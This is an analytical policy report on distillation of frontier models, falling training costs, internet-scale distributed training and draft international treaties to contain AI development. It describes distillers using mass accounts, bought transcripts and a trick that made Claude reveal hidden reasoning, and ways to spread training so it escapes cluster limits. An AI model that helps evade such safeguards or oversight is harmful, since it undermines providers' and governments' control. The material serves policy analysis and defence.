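Developers look first for unusual use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through about 3,500 accounts, or about one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock. Such use is easy to notice, but a legitimate company's software agents can look much the same.

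Moonshot's forwarding was far less noticeable. Anthropic counted 5,380 accounts in that network, so 300,000 requests over ten days come to fewer than six per account per day, and an ordinary customer might send more. At Moonshot's rate, Alibaba would have needed more than half a million accounts to match its peak. Detection can therefore force a distiller to pay for many more accounts and send fewer requests from each, but it can't reliably stop a distiller that does this.

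Even an accurate detector flags many honest customers when distillers are rare. Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 5,000 fraudulent ones run by distillers. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones would flag 4,950 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones.

Those mistakes do more harm with some countermeasures than with others. Anthropic can ask a suspicious account to verify its owner's identity, which takes an honest customer some time and requires giving up some privacy. The agencies also suggest secretly sending suspects to a weaker model, limiting the model's reasoning or subtly altering its answers. Honest customers would then pay for worse work without knowing it. If they used the answers in medicine or engineering, the harm could go well beyond wasted money. A visible block is fairer, though it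 also lets a distiller see which accounts to replace.

Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which gives a distiller less to copy but also makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude restore the hidden text. The company has since stopped new accounts on its programming service from altering the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning, so some legitimate programmers will lose a useful function.

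Companies can also share information about distillation, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began doing in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, The Insider reports. This matters because good defences on one model achieve little if a distiller can buy similar answers from another. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

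Some distillation needs no suspicious accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people were real users, so their behaviour would not have looked suspicious. As long as the best models are on general sale, developers can probably make distillation slower and more expensive, and protect a few dangerous skills by refusing to demonstrate them. They could stop it only by limiting release to chosen customers, and only if none of those customers passed on the answers.

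### Can a follower overtake?

Distillation alone mainly lets a follower keep up, because the student can't be trained until the teacher is available and usually ends up somewhat weaker. DeepSeek concluded in its R1 paper that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

A student can still surpass its teacher at some tasks. A developer can combine the strengths of several teachers, or start from distilled reasoning and continue training on problems whose answers a computer can check. A teacher may also be able to grade solutions it could not have written, which makes it useful even for a stronger student. But a company that overtakes a rival this way does so mostly through its own research and computing, with distillation providing a better starting point.

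Anthropic argues that this makes chip controls more important, because distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American think-tank IAPS, also recommends that policy on distillation address access to chips. Estimates of the computing required support only part of Anthropic's argument. Training K3 on a million long answers would take less than a thousandth of the computing used in its initial training, so a shortage of chips would hardly limit the copying. The shortage would limit how good a model the copier starts with and how far the copier can improve that model afterwards without a teacher.

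## Cheaper and dispersed training: how the computing barrier falls

A shortage of chips holds developers back less each year, because training a model to any given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier, a program that identifies what a photograph shows, to 93 per cent accuracy on the standard ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this example to explain how falling costs can spread a capability widely while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

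### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Training gets cheaper because chips perform more operations per dollar and because better methods get more out of each operation. In simplified notation:

performance = f(h(dollars))

Here h converts money into operations and f converts operations into performance, and both improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the number of operations needed for the ImageNet result every nine months. At these rates, over four years, better chips would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and better methods by a factor of about 40, for a combined factor of about 160. The cost actually fell by a factor of 200 from 2017 to 2021.

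As a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

If a large AI company, a small one and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, the large company is the first to build a model that can plan a serious cyberattack as training gets cheaper. The small company builds one later and the hobbyist later still, but by then the large company has a much stronger model. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers, which are few enough for a government to watch.

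Some potentially dangerous models take little computing power to train. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took around the same time, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A large developer may also build a dangerous model without noticing if nobody tests for the capability.

Leading AI companies' budgets are growing quickly, which widens their lead. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Leading companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so followers get some of the efficiency gains late.

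But the lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now improves them very little. Some kinds of misuse may work the same way. A model good enough to guide someone through making a known pathogen remains dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

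Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by that factor. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who looked at models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The high figure is the top of the 16 to 60 range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training.

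The result depends on the choice of models as well as the period. MIRI drew a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, so a few unusually efficient models can make the line much steeper. Newer models may also have trained on questions like those in the tests, which would make them look more capable than they are. Many of them reason at length before they answer, and training compute doesn't include the compute used for that reasoning.

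*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three other estimates near the bottom of the range, each a factor of about 3 or 4 a year. One is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the cost of running models on standard tests. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Without those effects, it fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

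In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only a 1.6-fold improvement a year when he holds the training data and model size fixed. His figure may be lower than the others because much of the progress comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality may account for most of the progress, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold.

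These estimates partly measure different things, so they don't all contradict one another. A follower benefits from anything that reduces the compute needed, including data written by a stronger model, so the broad estimates are more relevant to proliferation than Gundlach's. However, 60 is probably too high for the reasons above. Nobody has measured the rate well enough to rule out either 3 or 10.

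### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The time until a smaller amount of compute is enough is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ smaller amount) ÷ log(yearly gain)

For 10^24 FLOP the first ratio is 100. At a yearly gain of 10 times, the wait is log(100) ÷ log(10), or two years. The table gives the wait for three smaller amounts:

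| Yearly gain | Until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 14.7 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A foreign data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without an American licence. Those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, about a year to perform 10^25, and 39 days to perform 10^24. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, and is therefore out of reach under this limit, could be attempted in a year-long run next year and a six-week run the year after. A server with eight H100s could perform 10^23 operations in a year, so the last column shows roughly when a person with one such server could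 succeed.

These estimates assume that progress is steady and that followers learn the best methods as soon as somebody invents them. Secrecy would lengthen the waits. Cheaper chips would shorten them for anyone limited by money rather than by a rule. If operations per dollar keep doubling every two years and methods improve threefold a year, the cost falls a hundredfold in 3.2 years, compared with 4.2 years from better methods alone.

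The table also covers only followers who train their own model from scratch. Someone may publish or steal the weights of an equally capable model long before then.

A government could respond by lowering its threshold every year. Barnett points out that this requires monitoring ever smaller clusters, and that the approach would fail altogether if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

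### Training in several places at once

A developer can also get around a limit on the size of a cluster by dividing the training among several smaller ones. In ordinary training, the chips combine their adjustments to the model after every step, often more than once a second. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years this way at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

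DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 to reduce this traffic. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, sometimes as many as 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the shared copy, compresses that difference and sends it to the others.
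4. The sites average the differences and use the average to update the shared copy, which they all load for the next round.

In its simplest form, the update is:

new weights = old weights − s × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

If s is 1, the result is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives a noticeably better model than plain averaging.

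Compression reduces the traffic much further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 to record its position. This shrank the message for each block of 4,096 values from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and the message for the whole model from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later messages, so small but persistent adjustments eventually got through. The sites also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full updates at every step.

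The method uses compute less efficiently than training at a single site, because models that train apart diverge. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster for the same result.

Early versions of DiLoCo also had to wait for the slowest site. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more text, and sends back the combined result while every site keeps training. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site can rejoin later.

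In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the new system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that could drop broken machines. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips. The team also mixed different generations of Google's chips in one run, and added sites partway through when spare capacity became available. Both abilities would help someone who had gathered chips of several types in different buildings, as a smuggler's customer might.

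### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, finished by March 2026, was the largest collaborative training run over the internet at the time, according to its developers. Up to 20 participants at a time contributed updates, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Anyone could join, and at least 70 did during the run. A program tested whether their updates improved the model and rewarded participants through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

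The table compares the model with two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 by Prime Intellect and Consilience by Nous Research, and with two models trained in ordinary clusters. The compute figures come from the 6 × N × D rule. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
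|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 sites | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Several sites | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 sites | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 | One cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Consilience did no better on MMLU than random guessing, so Covenant-72B was a large improvement. It roughly matches the two models trained on ordinary clusters, but that is a low bar because one of them, Llama 2, came out in July 2023. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, a developer in early 2026 should have needed about a nineteenth of Llama 2's compute to match it, but Covenant-72B used more than half. Lidin and colleagues say that differences in data and training recipes make such comparisons imprecise.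 Those differences may also explain the lost efficiency, but the results don't show that training over the internet is as efficient as training on an ordinary cluster.

Google's experiments are better evidence on that point, because they compare the two ways of training on similar models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports average test scores of 64.1 per cent for the new method and 64.4 per cent for conventional training. Models of up to 9 billion parameters, with training divided among eight groups of chips, matched conventionally trained ones. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, roughly what existing connections between data centres can provide. The training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional training over similar distances.

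All these runs are small compared with frontier training. By a rough estimate, Kimi K3 used about 46 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet in 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a leading model from xAI that year. The compute used in internet runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in roughly five and a half years.

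Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had the largest such network ever. At its peak speed, it could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. A network as well funded as Bitcoin's could perform over a hundred times as many, but Bitcoin pays participants directly for their computing, and an open AI model might not earn enough to pay them.

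### Rules that count chips at one site

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train a model over the internet. The companies have enough chips to train frontier models, but their sites are huge and easy to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a feasible run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart that would draw 10 gigawatts in total, and a government could hardly overlook any one of those sites. Community runs are much harder to detect, but so far they are too small to reach a threshold set near the frontier.

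The difficult case is a well-funded company or state with several medium-sized sites. A developer could rent 757 H100s, just below the American limit, in each of 27 unconnected data centres, for a total of about 20,400 chips. That is slightly more than Moonshot reportedly leases from Alibaba. If the quality loss keeps growing with the number of sites as it did from one to eight, the run would need about 1.9 times the compute of a single cluster, and training K3 would take about two months instead of one. Each site would draw roughly one megawatt, compared with 25 for the single cluster.

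Nobody has shown that the method works for a model as large as K3. The 27 leases would also leave bills, contracts and regular traffic between the sites, and the linked sites would probably count as one under the American rule. But each operator would see only a customer with a few hundred chips. A small allowance is already enough to train a model like Covenant-72B. Even if all 20 of its participants had put their eight B200s each in one building, they would have used less than half of the limit of 12 million TPP.

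Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of any unmonitored cluster. A low enough limit would also restrict the size of models trained with DiLoCo, because every site has to hold the whole model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the other values stored with them, so a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 terabytes. Eight B200 GPUs have 1.5 terabytes. Pluralis Research, a start-up, partly avoids this constraint by giving each participant only some of the model's layers, but its largest run produced a model of only 8 billion parameters.

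Internet providers could also look for the regular bursts of data that such runs create, though Barnett expects a skilled developer might disguise them. A run may also depend on an ordinary company that could interrupt it. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and Cloudflare, an American firm, could have stopped the run, at least until the organisers found another provider.

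### What a delay is good for

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use "critical period" for what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. They expect it to be short, and conclude that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available. On this view, limits on compute only delay the spread of these capabilities, and their value depends on what people do before the limits stop working.

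The best use of the time is to help defenders with the leader's more capable models, as Anthropic tried to do with its restricted release of Mythos. The largest companies can also run many more copies of a model than an attacker, which helps even when the attacker's model is equally good. One year is probably enough to fix much of the software that large companies maintain. Two or three years would also give hospitals and power companies time to replace old systems, and governments time for slower preparations such as the DNA screening and stockpiling that Toner mentions.

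Those estimates assume that institutions start immediately, and governments are often slower. The US Commerce Department took about two years to go from investigating Megaspeed to blacklisting it. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in a little over a year. The developer also has to notice the capability and tell someone, or the delay will end before defenders know they need to use it. Heim and Pilz therefore want large developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results with governments.

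Some dangers may have no adequate defence, however long the delay. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an excellent protein-design model that still can't quickly find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. An attacker needs only one agent that works, while defenders have to identify the agent, then develop, manufacture and distribute a treatment. They also consider models that nobody can control, against which a better defensive model would help only if people could control the defensive model.

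Delay is still valuable against these dangers because it postpones the harm and leaves time to find a defence that nobody has thought of yet. But the number of people able to cause the harm keeps growing, so a temporary barrier isn't enough. Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare stronger controls on compute before such a capability appears, so that they could substantially delay its spread. Barnett doubts that controls on compute would last more than a few months without limits on research as well, because it is almost impossible to take back a more efficient method once people know it. The draft treaty he builds on would therefore restrict research into cheaper and more dispersed training, as well as the training itself.

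## A draft treaty: how a group of states would monitor and contain AI

Most of the controls described so far rely on a single government or company, so developers outside its reach can carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of a treaty meant to cover as many countries as possible. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

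An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues also borrow from both, but put the United States and China in charge. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only these two countries paused, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

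The two powers would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and could admit other states later. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, review training runs and classify research. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Limits on training and chips

The treaty has four main numerical limits:

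| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP for any training run | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance |
| 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| 10^24 FLOP for training a new model | Banned |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The chips must be in a monitored data centre |

These limits are low by current standards. Kimi K3's training took 22 times as much compute as the treaty would allow for a new model, by the rough estimate given earlier. Even Qwen3-1.7B, which can run on a laptop, would have needed approval. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit compute because inspectors can measure it.

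The treaty would let people keep running existing models, including K3, and train them a little further. Training K3 on a million long answers from another model, as in the distillation example, takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, below all three training limits. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would give a developer extra allowance under the American limit on rented chips, but not under the treaty, which counts every 8-bit operation in full.

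The limit of 16 H100s is meant to exempt hobbyists, since that many cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an undeclared cluster of that size could break the approval rule in 7.3 days, by performing 10^22 operations. It would take two years to perform 10^24 and break the ban.

A cluster also counts as too large if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Eight of the newer B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, are also too many. Every participant in the Covenant-72B training run had at least eight B200s, so the treaty would have required them all to move their chips into a monitored data centre.

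### Duties of chip makers and researchers

Inspectors would follow AI chips from the factories that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory, through packaging and assembly, to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production so that no country built up enough spare capacity to race ahead after leaving the treaty. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, could take part without signing. It does not belong to the NPT but already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

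Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would require the consent of the whole council. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them long after its owner has left the treaty. This rule could be hard for China to accept. The United States could keep vetoing sales of ASML's EUV machines, and the treaty would also limit China's efforts to catch up with TSMC by restricting research into better chips and ways of making them. China would also have to open its new chip industry to American inspectors.

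The research rules also cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for training it outside monitored data centres. Officials would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach, publish or carry out prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

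To enforce this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would have many more people to monitor if they also worried about unexpected discoveries elsewhere, since around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million.

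### What a member would have to do

Arden, a hypothetical medium-sized country, has a commercial data centre with 12,000 H100s, a university with 600, a bank with 200 and a start-up with 40. If Arden joins the treaty, it gets no vote on the council, but it can keep its chips and buy more.

On the first day, all owners of clusters above the limit must report them, and inspectors go to the large data centre to make sure no chips leave. The centre can keep running existing models. By day 100, the university's and the bank's chips must also be monitored. There would be too many clusters of this size to guard separately, so Arden moves the chips to the large data centre while inspectors watch. The university and the bank still own the chips and use them over the internet.

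The treaty is less clear about when the start-up must move its 40 chips. Its text gives members 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Two years seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

Within 120 days, Arden must also submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers, and then update it every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and get approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed.

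Inspectors then compare the register with suppliers' sales records. Suppose that suppliers sold 13,000 H100s to customers in Arden, 160 more than the 12,840 on the register. The gap may be innocent, since ten laboratories with 16 chips each wouldn't have to declare anything. But someone who had gathered all 160 in a warehouse could reach the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. The chips would draw only about 110 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to detect. Arden's police would have to look for them by interviewing technicians, examining sales records and perhaps posing as buyers.

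If a hospital in Arden wants to train a diagnostic model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, it must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China then come to the site, and either side can refuse. The hospital may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt medical models from some of these requirements, but the council could veto the exemption.

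If another member suspects that Arden is hiding a cluster, it can file a complaint, which Arden has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer. If the other member isn't satisfied, the council can order a challenge inspection, and Arden must open the suspected site within 24 hours. Both countries have to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

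The council's own members would face weaker checks. A challenge inspection requires every council member to agree, so China could block inspections of Chinese sites and the United States could block inspections of American ones. Scher and colleagues expect each power to rely heavily on its own intelligence services, and the treaty offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. A veto would also look suspicious, but the other power would have to decide, without an inspection, whether to ignore its suspicions or act on them alone.

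To leave the treaty, Arden would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable all its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This requirement is a response to North Korea, which left the NPT and went on to test nuclear weapons. It still depends on the departing state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would each install switches that could permanently shut off the other's clusters.

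### Pressure on a state that stays out

Now suppose Arden's neighbour, Belmar, has 3,000 H100s and refuses to join. Members stop selling it AI chips and the machines to make them. They also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, a category that goes back to the 28-nanometre process still common in cars and household appliances.

Belmar's companies could still rent monitored chips in member countries and pay for answers from existing models, unless the members banned that too. Members could offer security guarantees and better access to computing if Belmar joined. If it still refused, they could impose sanctions, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council.

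If there is credible evidence that Belmar is training a model above the limits or is about to, any member may take what the treaty calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying them by military force. Except in an emergency, the member must try other means first. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow Belmar's government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

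Belmar could become a target even if it were far from superintelligence, because the treaty presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build it. A run a tenth the size of K3's would be enough. Scher and colleagues justify the use of force as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and Belmar would not have attacked anyone, so many governments would probably reject the argument.

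Belmar's 3,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about four days, less time than a member has to respond to a complaint. Sanctions could not stop a run that short. But the treaty's limit is deliberately set below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect a model to be dangerous. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same chips about 13 months, which leaves time for pressure to work if somebody notices the run.

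### A single laboratory or mutual sabotage

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international laboratory, called MAGIC, the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. MAGIC's members would ban all other training above 10^24 FLOP and make cloud companies enforce the ban.

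MIRI's treaty uses the same figure two years later, by which time it had become more permissive. If training methods improved threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could produce a model that would have taken nine times as much compute in 2023.

Any country could join MAGIC and share in the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. The laboratory would vet its researchers, divide their work so that few of them knew all of it, and keep its systems off the internet. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and make them safer before building stronger ones. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single laboratory could slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also propose export controls on AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment for non-members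 and for members that broke the rules.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the great powers to restrain one another even without a treaty. If one country seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project. The country knows this, so it holds back. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

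The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose starts with spying and secret interference, such as altering training data so that the finished model performs poorly. A rival could then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Burying the data centre would offer some protection, but they estimate that it would take three to five times as long to build. They also want states to make their intentions clear, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers.

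The draft treaty's non-proliferation measures target terrorists and small hostile states rather than major powers. Governments would track advanced chips and protect the weights of the best models, while AI companies would block malicious users.

| | Scher and colleagues | Hausenloy and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all states, led by the United States and China | Open to all states | None needed |
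| Who may build more advanced AI | Nobody, until it is safe | One international laboratory | Any state whose rivals tolerate it |
| Enforcement | Chip bans, sanctions, then sabotage or force | National bans and export controls | Threat of sabotage or force |

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unworkable because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and nobody could check that a rival had stopped. MIRI's treaty partly addresses these objections with inspections and the threat of force. In practice, the treaty is closer than it seems to the deterrence Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because a state that threatens sabotage also needs to know where its rivals' chips are and how they are being used. The main difference is that the treaty has written limits and a council to review attacks, while under deterrence each state decides for itself which projects are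 too dangerous.

Deterrence also works best while training is concentrated in a few large data centres. A run spread over 27 small sites, like the example in the previous section, would be harder to sabotage. Once training has finished, destroying the data centre doesn't help if a copy of the model exists elsewhere.

### What governments could not undo

Barnett assumes that governments may one day want a treaty like MIRI's and asks what could make it impossible by then. He identifies 15 such developments and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

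| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI or heavier use of inference; creating a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; better distributed training; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
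| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; states refusing inspections; unwillingness to enforce the rules |

The losses Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Chips are easier to recover because they are physical and eventually wear out, though he thinks very wide distribution might still be irreversible in practice. Governments could cause some of these problems themselves by stockpiling chips before a ban or refusing to open military data centres.

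One loss can make another worse. For example, a thousand missing chips matter more if better methods let their owner train a dangerous model with them. Barnett lists no reliable warning sign that governments have waited too long, and argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to define one.

A dangerous model that already exists would be much harder to contain than one still in training. Suppose someone leaks a 100-billion-parameter model. Three H100s can hold its 200-gigabyte file, so an undeclared set of 16 could run five copies. To prevent even one copy from running, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to two. Even that would fail if someone compressed the weights to 4 bits each, because the file would shrink to 50 gigabytes and fit on one chip.

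Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and their timetable lists registration of single chips as "Never". The treaty can therefore stop someone from training a large model in secret but could not reliably stop people from running a small one.

K3's released file needs 20 H100s, just over the 16 that a cluster can have without being declared. Compressing the weights to 3 bits would shrink them to about 1.05 terabytes, which would fit on 16 H100s, probably with some loss of quality. Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. If so, inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters and check which models they were running, a far bigger job than looking for large training runs.

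For now, he recommends less demanding steps that would keep a treaty possible, such as tracking chips and selling chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections. He would also encourage small customers to rent chips from large data centres instead of buying them. The American rule of November 2026 could work against this if Chinese companies that can no longer rent turn to smuggled servers, which inspectors would be less likely to find.

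### Objections to the treaty

The treaty would give the United States and China enormous power over everyone else. They could amend it without the consent of other members, and a member that objected would have to give up its large clusters to leave. Scher and colleagues reply that fewer vetoes allow faster decisions and that the council can admit more states. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligence could leave control of it to between one and ten people. That is a reason to restrain companies, but it doesn't show why two governments should hold all the votes. Giving other members a say in amendments would partly address the objection without slowing inspections.

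Countries outside the treaty would lose the chance to build their own AI industry, even if they had no interest in superintelligence. They could join, but MIRI's treaty mainly offers members continued access to chips. MAGIC makes a better offer, because sharing the benefits is one of its central commitments.

Restricting research is perhaps the treaty's most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but think a compute limit would fail without them. If methods improve threefold a year, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could in five years match one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. A single discovery could also use up years of the safety margin. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

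They cite as a precedent a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. Whether that law violates free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped the main test case in 1979. AI research is also harder to separate into safe and dangerous topics than nuclear research, because a better way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

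The pause could also slow the safety research it is supposed to make time for. Researchers could study existing models, but they could not normally train a stronger one to test whether their methods still worked. MAGIC would allow such experiments, but the laboratory might create a system it could not control.

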